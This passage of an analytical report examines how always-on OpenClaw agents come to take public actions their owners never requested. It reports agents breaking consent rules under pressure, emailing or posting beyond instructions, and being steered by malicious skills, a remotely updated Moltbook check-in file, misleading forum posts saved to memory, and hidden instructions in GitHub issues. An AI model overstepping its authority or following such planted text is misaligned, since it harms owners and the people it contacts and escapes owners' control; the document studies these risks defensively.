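An owner who notices a change may not be able to undo it by restoring the old file. Tallam (2026), in *Layered Mutability*, gave a model a cautious self-description, then replaced it with one that favoured quick, decisive action. On a judge model's scale, the decisive trait rose from 2.0 to 7.0. Tallam let the agent build up memories under the new description and then restored the cautious one. The score fell only to 5.4, so about two-thirds of the change remained:

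(5.4 − 2.0) / (7.0 − 2.0) = 0.68

The experiment used one model and five test tasks, so the exact fraction means little. But the mechanism is plausible, so an owner who restores SOUL.md should probably also check MEMORY.md, USER.md and the daily notes.

### How the default rules on public actions changed

The July version of OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md* mainly separated actions by where they took effect. The agent could freely read files, search the web and work inside the workspace. It was supposed to ask before sending emails, tweets or public posts, before "anything that leaves the machine", and before anything it was uncertain about. The instruction "When in doubt, ask." also appeared at the end of a separate list of red lines.

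Under the October version, the agent may freely do "anything the user asked for", including sending emails and posts on the user's behalf. It should ask first only about "public or outbound actions the user did not request." This version no longer includes the general advice to ask when in doubt.

This makes a different amount of difference to each grade of prompting:

| Grade | Example | July 2026 | October 2026 |
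| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Specific request | "Email the plumber about Thursday" | Ask before sending, on a literal reading | Send |
| Standing instruction | "Answer my mail", followed three weeks later by a reply to a recruiter | Ask before sending | Unclear: send if the general order counts as a request |
| Neither | Emailing a journalist to dispute an article | Ask before sending | Ask before sending |

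The new wording is clearly better for specific requests. An owner who has just told the agent to email the plumber doesn't want it to ask for permission. Frequent questions like this might also teach owners to approve everything without reading it. The agent is still supposed to ask before taking actions that no instruction covers.

Standing instructions are the problem, because a model could reasonably treat "answer my mail" as a request for every later reply, or decide that an angry reply goes beyond anything the owner had in mind. The July rule avoided this question by requiring permission for any email. The October rule leaves the decision to the model and drops the old advice about what to do when uncertain. Heartbeats make the decision harder, because a checklist entry that the agent wrote for itself can look like a request from the user.

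SOUL.md changed in the same direction. In July, OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* told the agent to be careful with emails, tweets and "anything public", and bold with internal work such as reading and organising. It also included the line about asking when in doubt. A copy from November instead tells the agent to do what it is asked "fully" and to check before public or outbound actions "nobody asked for". "Nobody" is looser than "the user" in AGENTS.md. If a stranger asks the agent to publish a correction, the November wording doesn't require it to check first. A sensible model would probably still check with the owner, but the gap is unnecessary.

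The October rule may also be harder for a model to follow consistently. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that guided people through reflection exercises. Its replies averaged 3.8 sentences when it was told only to avoid long responses, and 2.3 when it was given an explicit two-sentence limit. The two prompts were used with different groups of people, so the comparison is not exact. When instructed to challenge people gently, the agent did so only 1.2% of the time. "Ask before sending an email" is closer to the sentence limit, while the October rule requires the model to interpret what its owner has requested.

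### Being proactive and pushing changes

The same AGENTS.md that restricts public actions also encourages the agent to find work. Both versions have a section headed "Be Proactive" that lists things to check two to four times a day, including social mentions. Reading a mention is not a public action, but it can show the model criticism of the owner during a turn meant for finding things to do. The section on group chats lists correcting important misinformation as a reason to speak, and a model might apply that advice to a public thread.

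In July, AGENTS.md went further and included an instruction not to "just reply HEARTBEAT_OK every time", while the default heartbeat prompt called for exactly that reply if nothing needed attention. The two instructions are compatible if something always needs attention, but when nothing does, the first gives the model a reason to look for something to do. The October version no longer includes that instruction.

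Both versions also list work the agent can do without asking, including "commit and push your own changes". In the version-control program Git, committing saves a set of changes and pushing sends them to another copy of the project, often on GitHub. The permission may be intended mainly for backups, because OpenClaw recommends keeping the workspace in a private Git repository, where pushed changes would not be public.

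But the permission is not limited to the workspace, and the same list includes checking on projects. An agent that has edited code in a public repository, and has a login that can write to it, could publish those edits with one command. In July the permission contradicted the rule to ask before anything left the machine. In October it still conflicts with the rule about unrequested outbound actions, unless the permission itself counts as a request. A model will probably follow the permission because it is more specific.

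An owner who never opened AGENTS.md did not decide to allow this. Limiting the default permission to the private workspace backup would be safer and would keep the useful part.

### Why written rules do not reliably stop an action

The rule in AGENTS.md about asking before sending an email is part of the model's prompt, and OpenClaw doesn't check the model's tool calls against it. Everything else in the prompt can therefore affect whether the model asks first or just sends the email. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that similar files provide no built-in confirmation that the agent followed the rules, so an owner may not notice when the agent breaks one.

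An instruction to finish the job can compete with an agent's other instructions, and OpenClaw's system prompt contains one. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) compared agents with and without instructions to keep working. In 439 pairs of runs, the agent broke a rule when told to persist but not when that instruction was absent. In half of those pairs, it broke the rule before receiving any reminder to continue, so the initial instructions to finish appear to have been enough to cause the violation.

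People can also pressure an agent into breaking a rule. *Concordat* (2026) tested customer-service agents that were required to get a clear yes from the customer before making a change. The agents followed this rule with cooperative customers, but under pressure, one running Claude Haiku broke it in 29 of 128 runs and one running GPT-4.1 broke it in 13 of 50. An owner may therefore learn little from days of quiet use about what the agent will do in an argument.

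Sometimes the model has the rule but fails to recognise that it applies. In *BABA-Bench* (2026), agents arranged medical care for patients and could consult written guidance on when they needed consent. They opened the guidance in 76% of runs, but those that had read it still often broke the rule, and some scheduled care without the patient's permission. The first such lapse typically came 42% of the way through a run, so running out of time does not explain these lapses.

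Long sessions may weaken rules further. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis of 1,650 sessions with the coding agent Claude Code, in which compliance fell as the agent wrote more functions. The result was exploratory, but it is relevant to agents whose heartbeats share one long conversation.

The choice of model also makes a large difference. *Safe Personal RSI* (2026), a technical report on a personal health assistant, tested instruction changes that encouraged more initiative and fewer questions. On the small model Qwen3-14B, the first of these edits raised violations from 21 to 39 in 140 runs, and a more aggressive one raised them to 55. On GPT-5.6 Sol, the edits led to at most one violation. An owner who switches to a cheaper model to save money on heartbeats could therefore weaken the written rules without editing them.

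A more specific instruction can also override a general caution, and often should. Nine of the thirteen agents on Moltbook had the default SOUL.md, which includes advice to ask when in doubt before acting externally. They posted publicly throughout the week because a shared checklist required them to comment in every session. The researchers intended this, but an owner who writes "blog often" and forgets about it creates the same override by accident.

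### The case for plain text

Written rules can still help. In *Safe Personal RSI*, a broad handwritten rule about the owner's authority reduced violations on GPT-5.6 Luna from 9 in 84 attack runs to none. Safe completion of tasks rose from 78 to 87 out of 87, so the agent did not become safer simply by refusing to work. The rule worked as well as a much more elaborate repair procedure. In a separate test on Qwen3-14B, under stronger attacks, a narrower rule against sharing passwords and verification codes only reduced violations from 58 to 56 in 84 runs. An owner is therefore better off with a rule about who can authorise an action than with a list of particular secrets to protect.

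In a simulated computer system, So and colleagues found that the rule to ask the owner first alone prevented most of the harm with three of the models they tested. On a different task, involving login credentials, two weaker models did not reliably follow any of the written safeguards.

Owners can also use text to set rules that are awkward to program. An owner can write "Ask before writing to anyone I have argued with" in a few seconds, and a capable model can usually apply it, while a software check would need some way to identify an argument. The owner can also reread the rule and revise it in ordinary language. Tallam ranks the persona file as the easiest part of an agent to inspect and restore, but also finds that restoring it may not be enough.

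The average compliance rate for written rules is a poor guide to whether an agent will follow a particular rule. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) examined changes that coding agents had made in projects with instruction files. The agents followed the instructions more often than not, but they followed some almost perfectly and others not at all. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* cites another evaluation in which compliance was 67% when the rules were only in the prompt and 88% when software outside the model checked them. Written rules are probably adequate for setting tone and routine preferences, and for preventing mistakes that the owner can easily reverse. An owner who can't accept an occasional unwanted public post needs a check that runs outside the model.

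## Shared skills and online content: how strangers' text sets the agent's tasks

People other than the owner write much of the text that an always-on agent acts on. Some of it comes in skills, which the owner or the agent can download from a public registry. The agent also reads posts, emails and web pages during its timed turns. A single skill can give the agent a recurring public task, and a misleading post can affect the advice the agent later gives its owner.

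### What a skill contains

A skill is a folder with a main file called SKILL.md. The file starts with a short header containing the skill's name and description, followed by instructions in ordinary language. The folder can also include scripts and reference material. A skill for blogging, for example, might contain advice on when to write a post and a script that uploads it.

According to OpenClaw's documentation from May 2026, the system prompt lists only the name, description and location of each available skill. *SkillProbe* (2026) explains that a skill's full instructions enter the model's context only when a task requires them.

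The skill's author therefore has some influence over when the model uses it. A description such as "use whenever a project reaches a milestone" could lead the model to open a blogging skill during a heartbeat, even though nobody had mentioned the blog. Authors can prevent this with a setting that keeps the skill out of the normal prompt, so it runs only when the owner types its command. This setting would be sensible for any skill that publishes, but it is off by default.

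A downloaded skill can also replace one that came with OpenClaw. Downloads go into the workspace by default, and if a skill there has the same name as a bundled one, OpenClaw uses the workspace copy. An owner who installs a stranger's skill for a familiar service could unknowingly change how the agent uses that service.

### How skills reach an agent

ClawHub is the public registry for OpenClaw skills. According to OpenClaw's *ClawHub*, anyone whose GitHub account is old enough can upload a skill. The minimum age was one week in May, but an apparently unofficial guide, also titled *ClawHub*, now lists it as 14 days. An owner installs a skill with one command, and the agent can use it from the next turn.

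The agent can run the same command. OpenClaw's code repository includes a skill for this, and the skill's description, reproduced in agent-skills.md's *ClawHub CLI*, recommends using it to fetch new skills "on the fly". Suppose an owner has told the agent to promote an open-source project, and the agent finds a forum where it has no way to post. It could search ClawHub, install a posting skill and use it at the next heartbeat. The owner chose neither the forum nor the person who wrote the instructions the agent is now following.

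OpenClaw refuses to install a release that ClawHub has marked as malicious. If a release only needs review, the install command prints a summary of the audit and then continues, according to the unofficial guide. When the agent runs the command, that summary goes to the model, and the owner may never see it. Skills are unrestricted by default, but owners who want to make the decision themselves can list the skills an agent may use. They can also set an install policy, a program on their own machine that allows or blocks each installation.

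### What audits of the marketplaces found

Attackers began using ClawHub early. In February, Koi Security flagged 341 of the 2,857 skills then on the site as malicious, and 335 of those belonged to one campaign. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports that by 5 February a second team had traced at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had uploaded 677. The skills stole passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency wallet data.

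These totals of malicious skills mostly reflect how many copies a few attackers uploaded. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills on ClawHub by hand, but it counted reposted copies separately and left some flagged skills unchecked. Automated scans disagree even more. *Context Matters* (2026) reports that marketplaces' scans flagged 46.8% of skills as suspicious on ClawHub, 23% on Skills.sh and 6% on SkillsDirectory. Differences between the scanners may explain much of that range.

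Honest skills that publish things are more relevant to unrequested public posting than theft, which is a serious problem but isn't usually the cause. It therefore helps to know what skills can do as well as how many are malicious. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured these separately for 6,309 skills, examined between 28 July and 25 August 2026. Of these, 2,362 came from ClawHub and the rest from another marketplace, SkillsMP. A model read every file in each skill and listed the skill's apparent capabilities, and the researchers also ran skills in an isolated environment and recorded what happened.

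About 5% of the skills were judged suspicious or malicious, and 70% had at least one capability that the researchers considered elevated. Half could run shell commands, 31% could send data over the network and 13% could access credentials. The network figure includes skills that contact a service for reasons other than publishing, and a skill with no code can still instruct the agent to post with tools it already has, so the figure doesn't measure how many skills lead to publishing.

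The sample also came from the middle of the popularity range, so these rates do not apply to either marketplace as a whole. A model assessed the skills' capabilities by reading their files, and the researchers, most of whom work for a security company, have not released their scoring rules. They checked for missed threats by reading 140 supposedly benign skills in full and found none, which puts the miss rate below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. They had no comparable figure for false alarms.

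An owner can learn very little about these capabilities from a skill's header. Skill authors can list tools there, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills with readable headers (13%) had such a list. The list approves tools in advance but doesn't restrict the skill to them. In at least one major agent, it removes the confirmation prompts for the listed tools and leaves every other tool available. Pandey and colleagues found that 59% of the lists, and 88% of those on ClawHub, left out something the skill could do.

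### What ClawHub has changed

In March, ClawHub scanned skills only after publishing them. Since 13 October, according to the unofficial guide, it has held back every new version until it passes two automated checks, and a version stays unpublished if a scanner fails. This prevents agents from installing a malicious skill before it has been scanned. It helps less against skills designed to evade the scanners. In June, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported five malicious skills that had passed ClawHub's scans.

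ClawHub used to hide a skill automatically after enough users reported it. It withdrew the rule after learning that four ordinary accounts could hide any skill, including official ones, and moderators now review the reports.

A skill that openly sets up a recurring public task, such as posting every four hours, could pass ClawHub's checks. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) lists five checks that a model was making in July, of which "Persistence & Privilege" seems most relevant to such a skill. But the skill could still pass because OpenClaw's *Security Audits* describes the main test as coherence, meaning whether a skill's name, summary and requested authority match its contents. Its example is a publishing skill that receives the status "Review" and a medium risk level without being malicious. Allowing such skills is reasonable for a registry, because some owners want them. But "Review" also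 lets an installation continue after printing a summary, so an agent could install the skill without its owner reading the warning.

### Moltbook: one link and a recurring task

Moltbook, the social network for agents, opened in late January 2026 and spread through a skill. *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (Willison, 2026) describes how an agent joined. The home page gave the owner one line to send to the agent, asking it to follow the instructions in a linked skill file. The agent registered an account and sent back a claim link, and the owner then posted a tweet to verify ownership.

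The skill file contained commands for downloading four files into the agent's skills folder. The files came straight from Moltbook, so installing them involved none of ClawHub's checks. Other commands let the agent read the site, write posts and comments, and create forums.

An instruction further down kept agents coming back. It called for a new entry in the HEARTBEAT.md checklist, with the heading "Moltbook (every 4+ hours)". If it had been "4+ hours since last Moltbook check", as Willison quotes the condition, the agent was supposed to fetch heartbeat.md from Moltbook's website "and follow it", then record the time in its memory.

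Checks were meant to be at least four hours apart, so an agent could make up to six a day, and no check would be due at most of OpenClaw's half-hourly heartbeats. The interval also depended on the model recording the time of each check and reading it correctly later. If it failed to record one, the next heartbeat could start another check half an hour later.

An agent did not have to post at every check, but one that posted at one check in three would publish 60 posts in 30 days without further instruction from its owner. The rate can be much higher with a more demanding checklist. Wilson and colleagues scheduled their thirteen Moltbook agents to start a session every 20 minutes. Each agent completed about 400 sessions in the week, for a total of about 5,200 from one shared checklist, although the researchers restarted some of them by hand.

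How much an ordinary owner agreed to is debatable. Moltbook's home page said agents "share, discuss, and upvote" there, so an owner who sent the link could expect some posts. In that sense, a standing instruction probably covers ordinary posts on the site. But the owner's message only asked the agent to follow the instructions for joining. Moltbook's developers wrote the instruction to return every four hours, and the agent copied it into a file that also holds the owner's instructions. A month later, the owner might not remember where the entry came from.

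*When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that Moltbook agents are closer to programmable personas than to independent actors, because people write the configuration files that define their behaviour. This usefully corrects the more excited accounts of the site. But Moltbook's developers sometimes wrote the relevant lines, so the fact that a person wrote them does not show that the agent's owner chose the behaviour.

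The skill also influenced what agents wrote about. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, notes that it suggested topics such as "share something you helped your human with today". An agent that followed this suggestion would publish its owner's affairs. Willison quotes a post in which an agent named its owner and described how it could now control the owner's phone over the internet. The post doesn't show whether the owner had asked for the post. Li found that only 2.5% of posts matched the suggested topics, though Li searched for particular patterns and could have missed looser imitations.

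To stop this, an owner would have to remove the entry in HEARTBEAT.md. Deleting only the skill's folder would leave that entry, which contained everything the agent needed to fetch its next instructions.

### When the instructions can change after installation

The recurring entry had the agent fetch the current version of heartbeat.md from Moltbook's website each time, instead of using the copy it had saved when it joined. This let the developers fix mistakes and add features without asking every owner to update. But an owner who had carefully read the original file could not know what instructions the agent would be following a week later.

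| | Skill installed from ClawHub | Moltbook's check-in file |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can change the text | The publisher, by releasing a new version | Anyone who controls Moltbook's website |
| When the change reaches the agent | When someone runs an update command | At the next check, usually within hours |
| ClawHub's checks | Before publication, since October 2026 | None |
| Record of what the agent followed | A version number saved in the workspace | At best, a copy in the session transcript |

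Willison warned that Moltbook's owner might turn against its users or that someone might break into the site. In either case, a single edit could give thousands of agents a new task within hours. Even a well-meant edit could cause trouble. If the developers had added a friendly suggestion to recommend Moltbook on other sites, agents with logins for those sites might have started doing so. A capable model would probably refuse a plainly harmful order, but this suggestion would look harmless.

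The security concern proved justified on 31 January, the day after Willison's post, when Moltbook went offline because researchers at the security firm Wiz had found its database open to the public. Li reports that the database exposed about 1.5 million access keys, which let anyone who had them post as the corresponding agents. This is a different weakness from a changed instruction file, but owners were relying on the same small site to protect both the keys and the file.

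A skill on ClawHub can contain the same kind of instruction to fetch a remote file. The scanners can inspect the link and perhaps the file's current contents, but the file can change after the scan. Agents could avoid most of the problem by keeping a local copy and showing the owner any changes before adopting them, though updates would be slower and the owner would have more to read.

### What posting times can reveal

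Moltbook's skill could produce posts on a timer, but owners could also tell their agents what to post. Several researchers have tried to distinguish the two kinds of post by when accounts were active.

Li, at Tsinghua University, collected 226,938 posts from the site's first two weeks and measured how much the gaps between each account's posts varied, using the coefficient of variation (CoV), which is the standard deviation of the gaps divided by their mean. For example, an account with four 4-hour gaps has a CoV of 0, while one with gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours has the same mean gap but a CoV of 1.3. Li reasoned that an agent on a timer would post at regular intervals and that a person's interventions would make the gaps uneven.

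| CoV of the gaps | Li's interpretation | Accounts | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1.0 | Unclear | 2,941 | 29.9% |
| Above 1.0 | Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% |

The 54.8% is a share of the accounts Li could classify, which were those with at least five posts. This left out 82% of all accounts. The regular accounts posted about twice as often as the irregular ones (a median of 11.3 posts a day against 5.0), so the irregular accounts probably made up a smaller share of posts than of accounts.

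A more basic difficulty is that an agent can post irregularly without any human involvement. Suppose an agent checks Moltbook at exact intervals and posts at each check with probability p. The number of checks from one post to the next then has a mean of 1/p and a standard deviation of √(1 − p)/p, so

CoV = √(1 − p)

If the agent posts at half of its checks, the coefficient of variation (CoV) is 0.71 and Li's method classifies it as unclear. The method classifies it as autonomous only if it posts at more than three-quarters of its checks, even though nobody has steered it in either case.

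Interruptions can push an agent's CoV above 1. An agent with 20 gaps of four hours, followed by a gap of 48 hours because its owner's laptop was off, has a CoV of about 1.5. Moltbook shut down for about 44 hours during Li's two weeks, which could have had a similar effect on agents that posted both before and after the shutdown.

Li had no accounts whose owners had disclosed how they used them, and relied mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. When the site returned, owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, which Li interprets as human-steered accounts returning first. Elsewhere, Li reports a high share of regular accounts in the days after the restart and says this is because timer-driven agents needed no manual work and resumed before the human operators. These two explanations contradict each other.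 Also, an owner who reconnects an agent quickly may still let it choose its own posts.

*Form Without Function* (2026) gives more reason for doubt. It looked at 100 of the most active agents and found irregular timing in 99 of them, but with a median gap of less than four minutes between actions, a pace people could hardly have kept up by hand. The study counted comments as well as posts and used a lower threshold for irregularity (0.7), so its figures are not directly comparable with Li's. It still provides many examples of automated accounts with irregular timing.

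*Let There Be Claws* (2026) found that all 20 of the most active agents it examined favoured certain hours of the day, and some did most of their posting within a few hours. This could reflect their owners' waking hours, a setting for active hours, or a computer that was only on in the evening. *Autoreflection* (2026) criticises Li's method and lists other causes of irregular timing, such as replies to mentions, rate limits and an owner running out of paid model usage. It concludes that regular timing is good evidence of automation but irregular timing is only weak evidence of a person, and that inference seems right to me.

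On that reading, the 15.3% is the more useful of Li's figures. It suggests that at least a substantial minority of the frequent posters ran on something like a timer, and the true share could be much higher. But a person may have requested the automated posts, for example by setting up a program to flood the site. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all on one day, and attributed them to a coordinated operation.

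Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including agents' claims to be conscious and a mock religion about crustaceans, and found that none started with an account that clearly posted at regular intervals. This result has the same weakness as the rest of the timing evidence, but Li also cites independent evidence from Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who found that several of the most widely shared screenshots either led back to people's marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist. The strangest early posts on Moltbook are therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone.

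### Background reading and the agent's memory

A post can influence an agent without containing an instruction. Because heartbeats normally share the owner's session, a forum post the agent read during a heartbeat at 14:00 can affect the advice it gives the owner at 14:10, and the owner may not know the agent read anything.

In *Mind Your HEARTBEAT!*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how far this influence goes. They built MissClaw, an isolated replica of Moltbook, to control what the agents read without exposing real users to false claims. Their five agents ran the 24 January 2026 version of OpenClaw on Claude Haiku 4.5 and differed only in their persona files.

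The researchers wrote misleading posts for nine scenarios in three domains. In software security, a post recommended a version of a program with a known vulnerability. The financial posts favoured the riskier of two fictional cryptocurrency services, and the academic posts cited papers that did not exist. After the agent read a post during a heartbeat, the researchers gave it a related task from its user and had a model judge whether the answer relied on the false information.

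In the first experiment, the task followed immediately in the same session. When the post appeared to come from a moderator and all the comments agreed with it, the agent with a bold persona gave a misled answer 61% of the time, the highest rate of the five personas. The average was about 47%, and the sceptical agent's rate was 17%. Agreement among the commenters mattered more than the author's status.

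Access to web search made little difference overall, but in the financial scenarios the bold agent did worse with search (92%) than without it (67%). The services were fictional, so a search presumably found nothing to contradict the post.

The second experiment tested whether the false information would last. After the heartbeat and some unrelated tasks, the user asked the agent to save what it had learned, in wording that ranged from a casual hint to an explicit request to review the session and update MEMORY.md. The researchers then started a new session and gave the agent the related task. A third experiment repeated this with a more realistic forum, where only one of the 20 initial posts was misleading.

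| User's request to save | Saved the false claim (one post) | Misled answer in a new session (one post) | Saved the false claim (one post in 20) | Misled answer in a new session (one post in 20) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 27% | 18% | 9% | 4% |
| Polite request | 40% | 24% | 18% | 11% |
| Direct instruction | 64% | 42% | 13% | 7% |
| Explicit request to update MEMORY.md | 91% | 76% | 29% | 18% |

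These figures are for agents without web search. With search, the 76% fell to 42% and the 18% in the bottom row fell to 11%.

The rates of 91% and 76% come from a demanding set of conditions: the agent was sent to one particular post, the comments all supported it, and the user then explicitly asked the agent to save the session's findings to long-term memory. When the user made no request, the agents saved none of the false claims. The effect was also considerably smaller in the more realistic forum. Five agents and nine scenarios give only 45 combinations, and 18% is eight of them, so small differences between the rows mean little.

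Even so, asking an agent to save the day's work is an ordinary request. The owner would be thinking of the conversation, but the session also contains whatever the agent read in the background. If the agent saves a claim to MEMORY.md without its source, the model may later present it as prior knowledge.

The study measured advice and choices, not public posting, but the same influence could plausibly affect what agents publish. Suppose an owner has told an agent to write a weekly newsletter about software security. The agent reads a stranger's confident recommendation for a faulty software version, with several approving comments, and repeats it to the newsletter's readers. How often this would happen is unknown, especially with stronger models than the one tested.

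OpenClaw has also changed since January. In February a developer proposed removing heartbeats from the session's transcript when they ended with nothing to report, which would keep some of what the agent read in the background out of later conversations. Zhang and colleagues argue that this doesn't solve the underlying problem, because the agent still reads outside content in the session it uses to talk to its owner.

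Running heartbeats in a fresh session would separate the two more completely. The researchers suggest doing this and recording the source of each memory, but they tested neither. A fresh session would not remove a false claim already in MEMORY.md. A recorded source would at least let the owner see that a recommendation came from a forum post and delete it.

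## Standing access to email, GitHub and social accounts

A stranger's post or a downloaded skill can give an agent a task, but the agent needs a login to carry it out in public. Owners usually provide that login during setup for one purpose, such as sorting the inbox. The agent then has it on every later turn, including heartbeats at night.

### How an agent gets and keeps access

The simplest standing credential is a stored password. *LivePI* (2026), a benchmark of attacks on agents, used OpenClaw version 2026.3.24 with an email skill that had a working login. The agent could read the inbox and email outside recipients. It could run the skill's commands through OpenClaw's general shell tool, so blocking OpenClaw's own message tool would not have stopped it from sending email.

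An access token is a string of characters that a program presents to a service instead of a password. The owner can usually limit what a token allows, and can cancel it without changing the password. A logged-in browser has no such limits, so if the owner is signed in to a social network in a browser that OpenClaw controls, the agent can post by filling in the same form the owner would use.

A Telegram bot has its own name and token, but an agent linked to the owner's personal WhatsApp account sends messages from the owner's number.

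Programmers often have another login on their machines, for GitHub's command-line tool, gh. According to GitHub's *gh auth login*, the tool normally opens a browser for the user to approve the login, then saves a token in the system's credential store. If it can't use the store, it writes the token to a plain text file. An owner may have logged in years before installing an agent. *Agents of Chaos* notes that OpenClaw on a personal machine can by default access all the files, credentials and services there. The agent can therefore use gh under the owner's name, even if the owner never decided to connect the agent to GitHub.

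Expiry dates don't reliably end this access. GitHub allows tokens that never expire. It removes tokens that go unused for a year, but an agent that checks GitHub every day won't reach that limit. The gh tool can request expiring tokens, but it refreshes them automatically, so a running agent keeps its access. A short lifetime does make a stolen token less useful.

### Why a valid login does not show that anyone asked

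Suppose an owner asks the agent at noon to email the plumber, and at 03:00 a heartbeat leads the agent to email a journalist. The agent sends both emails through the same mail server with the same credential. The server checks that the credential is valid and allows sending, and accepts both. Only the transcript on the owner's side shows that the owner asked for the first email but not the second.

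To post a comment on GitHub, a program sends the text, the issue number and a token. The sample response in GitHub's *REST API endpoints for issue comments* includes the account that posted, the time and the account's relationship to the project. It has no field showing whether anyone asked for the comment. It lists the account type as "User", but that doesn't establish that a person wrote the text.

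Access tokens were not designed to show whether the owner asked for a particular action. A service issues a token before the agent acts, often months before, so the token can only specify the kinds of action the owner was willing to allow. A token that permits an agent to send email can be mistaken for a standing instruction to send it.

Developers sometimes treat giving an agent a task as consent to everything it does. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 test of a proprietary assistant that worked on GitHub issues. Its developers argued that users who tagged an issue for review were "consenting to any and all actions performed by the agent". The testers showed that an outsider could hide instructions in the issue's text that the assistant would process but a person looking at the page would not see, so a user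 could hardly have consented to them.

One Google permission lets a Gmail add-on manage drafts and send emails "when you interact with the add-on", so a person has to be using the add-on at the time. This comes somewhat closer to recording a request, but it doesn't show that the person wanted a particular email. It would also be of little use to an agent that works while its owner is asleep. The owner would have to approve the individual message to provide firm evidence of a request.

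### Gmail has no permission for drafts alone

None of the permissions, or scopes, that Google lists for Gmail lets an agent write drafts without also letting it send them, though that would be an obvious compromise.

| Gmail permission | Read the inbox | Manage drafts | Send |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gmail.readonly | Yes | No | No |
| gmail.send | No | No | Yes |
| gmail.compose | No | Yes | Yes |
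| gmail.modify | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Full access | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Another permission, gmail.insert, lets a program add messages to the mailbox, but Google's description does not mention drafts. An owner who wants the agent to save drafts in Gmail therefore has to let it send email as well. Alternatively, the owner can grant only gmail.readonly and have the agent put its suggested replies in a private chat or a local file. The owner then has to copy each reply into Gmail, but the agent can't use that token to send email, whatever instructions it has picked up.

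Google's risk labels could mislead an owner who is trying to prevent unrequested public actions. Google classifies gmail.send as "sensitive" and gmail.readonly as "restricted", a category with stricter requirements for developers. This makes sense for privacy, since a mailbox may contain years of correspondence. But gmail.send is the riskier permission for unrequested public actions, because an agent with read-only access can't use it to email anyone.

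How an agent connects to a mailbox also affects what it can do there. Many mail programs, and email skills like the one in *LivePI*, use the older protocols IMAP for reading and SMTP for sending. According to Google's *Restricted Scopes*, using either protocol requires the full-access permission, which also covers permanent deletion. So an agent that connects to Gmail over IMAP just to read mail has a token that also allows it to send. OpenClaw's newer mailbox watcher passes messages to a restricted agent that cannot send, but OpenClaw itself enforces that restriction, so it would not apply to another program with the same token.

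### What GitHub's permissions separate

GitHub offers finer distinctions for some tokens. According to GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens*, an owner can limit a fine-grained token to chosen repositories and give it separate permissions for issues, pull requests, code and websites. A classic token has broader scopes and works in every repository that the owner can access.

| Action | Permission on a fine-grained token | Scope on a classic token |
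| --- | --- | --- |
| Read comments | Issues or Pull requests (read) | None for public repositories, repo for private ones |
| Post a comment | Issues or Pull requests (write) | public_repo or repo |
| Open a pull request | Pull requests (write) | public_repo or repo |
| Push code | Contents (write) | public_repo or repo |
| Create a website with GitHub Pages | Pages (write) and Administration (write) | repo |
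| Add a page to an existing Pages site | Contents (write) | public_repo or repo |

A fine-grained token can therefore allow reading without commenting. It can also allow comments without pull requests, if the owner grants write access to issues only. But it can't allow only comments, because the same permission also covers opening issues and editing or deleting comments.

An agent with write access to a repository's code can normally add a blog post to an existing GitHub Pages site without the Pages permission. Creating the site requires two separate write permissions, but once it exists, GitHub publishes any static files pushed to the repository. If the agent's AGENTS.md still has the default line allowing it to commit and push its own changes, the agent may treat the post as routine work.

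Classic tokens allow much less separation between read and write access. According to GitHub's *Scopes for OAuth apps*, the repo scope gives full read and write access to public and private repositories, while public_repo gives both for public ones only. A login through gh always includes repo and permission to publish gists, which are short shared files, and the user can't remove either scope, according to GitHub's *gh auth refresh*. An owner can avoid this by giving gh a fine-grained token through an environment variable, but the ordinary login is much easier.

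Fine-grained tokens also can't be used to contribute to public repositories where the user is not a member, so an agent meant to fix bugs in strangers' open-source projects needs a classic token. If that token belongs to the owner's main account and has the repo scope, it gives the agent write access to the owner's private code. GitHub calls this limitation of fine-grained tokens temporary and says it is working to remove it.

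Even a token labelled read-only may allow some public actions. In the community discussion *Fine-grained PAT with "read-only" Issues permissions can still create issues*, a user reported opening an issue in an organisation's public repository with a token that had only read access to issues. Another user saw the same thing with GitHub App tokens. Their explanation is that GitHub lets anyone open issues in a public repository and so doesn't apply the token's narrower limit. These are users' reports, and GitHub's documentation lists write access as a requirement for opening issues. An owner who relies on a read-only token to stop an agent from posting should first test it on their own repository.

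### The owner's accounts or the agent's own

When an agent uses its owner's accounts, everything it publishes appears under the owner's name. GitHub describes personal access tokens as a way to act "on behalf of yourself", and a comment posted with one looks like the owner typed it. Recipients know whom to contact, but they may blame the owner for an insult the owner has never seen. The owner might notice, because the message may be in the sent folder and any reply arrives in the owner's inbox. The agent can also read whatever else the account contains.

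Separate accounts protect the owner's data better. A new mailbox contains none of the owner's old email, and a classic GitHub token for the agent's account gives no access to the owner's private repositories unless the owner has shared them. This works only if the agent can't reach the owner's logins some other way, such as through a shared computer. Still, the added protection gives a careful owner a good reason to let the agent contribute to strangers' projects under its own name.

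When an agent has its own account, the people it writes to may have no way to reach its owner. Ash, one of the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, wrote from a Proton Mail address beginning "ash-autonomous" and used the subject line "Hello from Ash - Autonomous AI Agent". Recipients could tell that software had written to them, but the address did not identify Ash's owner. This hardly mattered in a laboratory where the first recipients were colleagues. A stranger who replied with a complaint would be writing to a mailbox that the agent manages, and the owner might never see it. The email provider may not know who the owner is either, especially if the agent supplied the registration details. An owner could fix much of this by putting a name and contact address in the agent's profile, but having a separate account doesn't require it.

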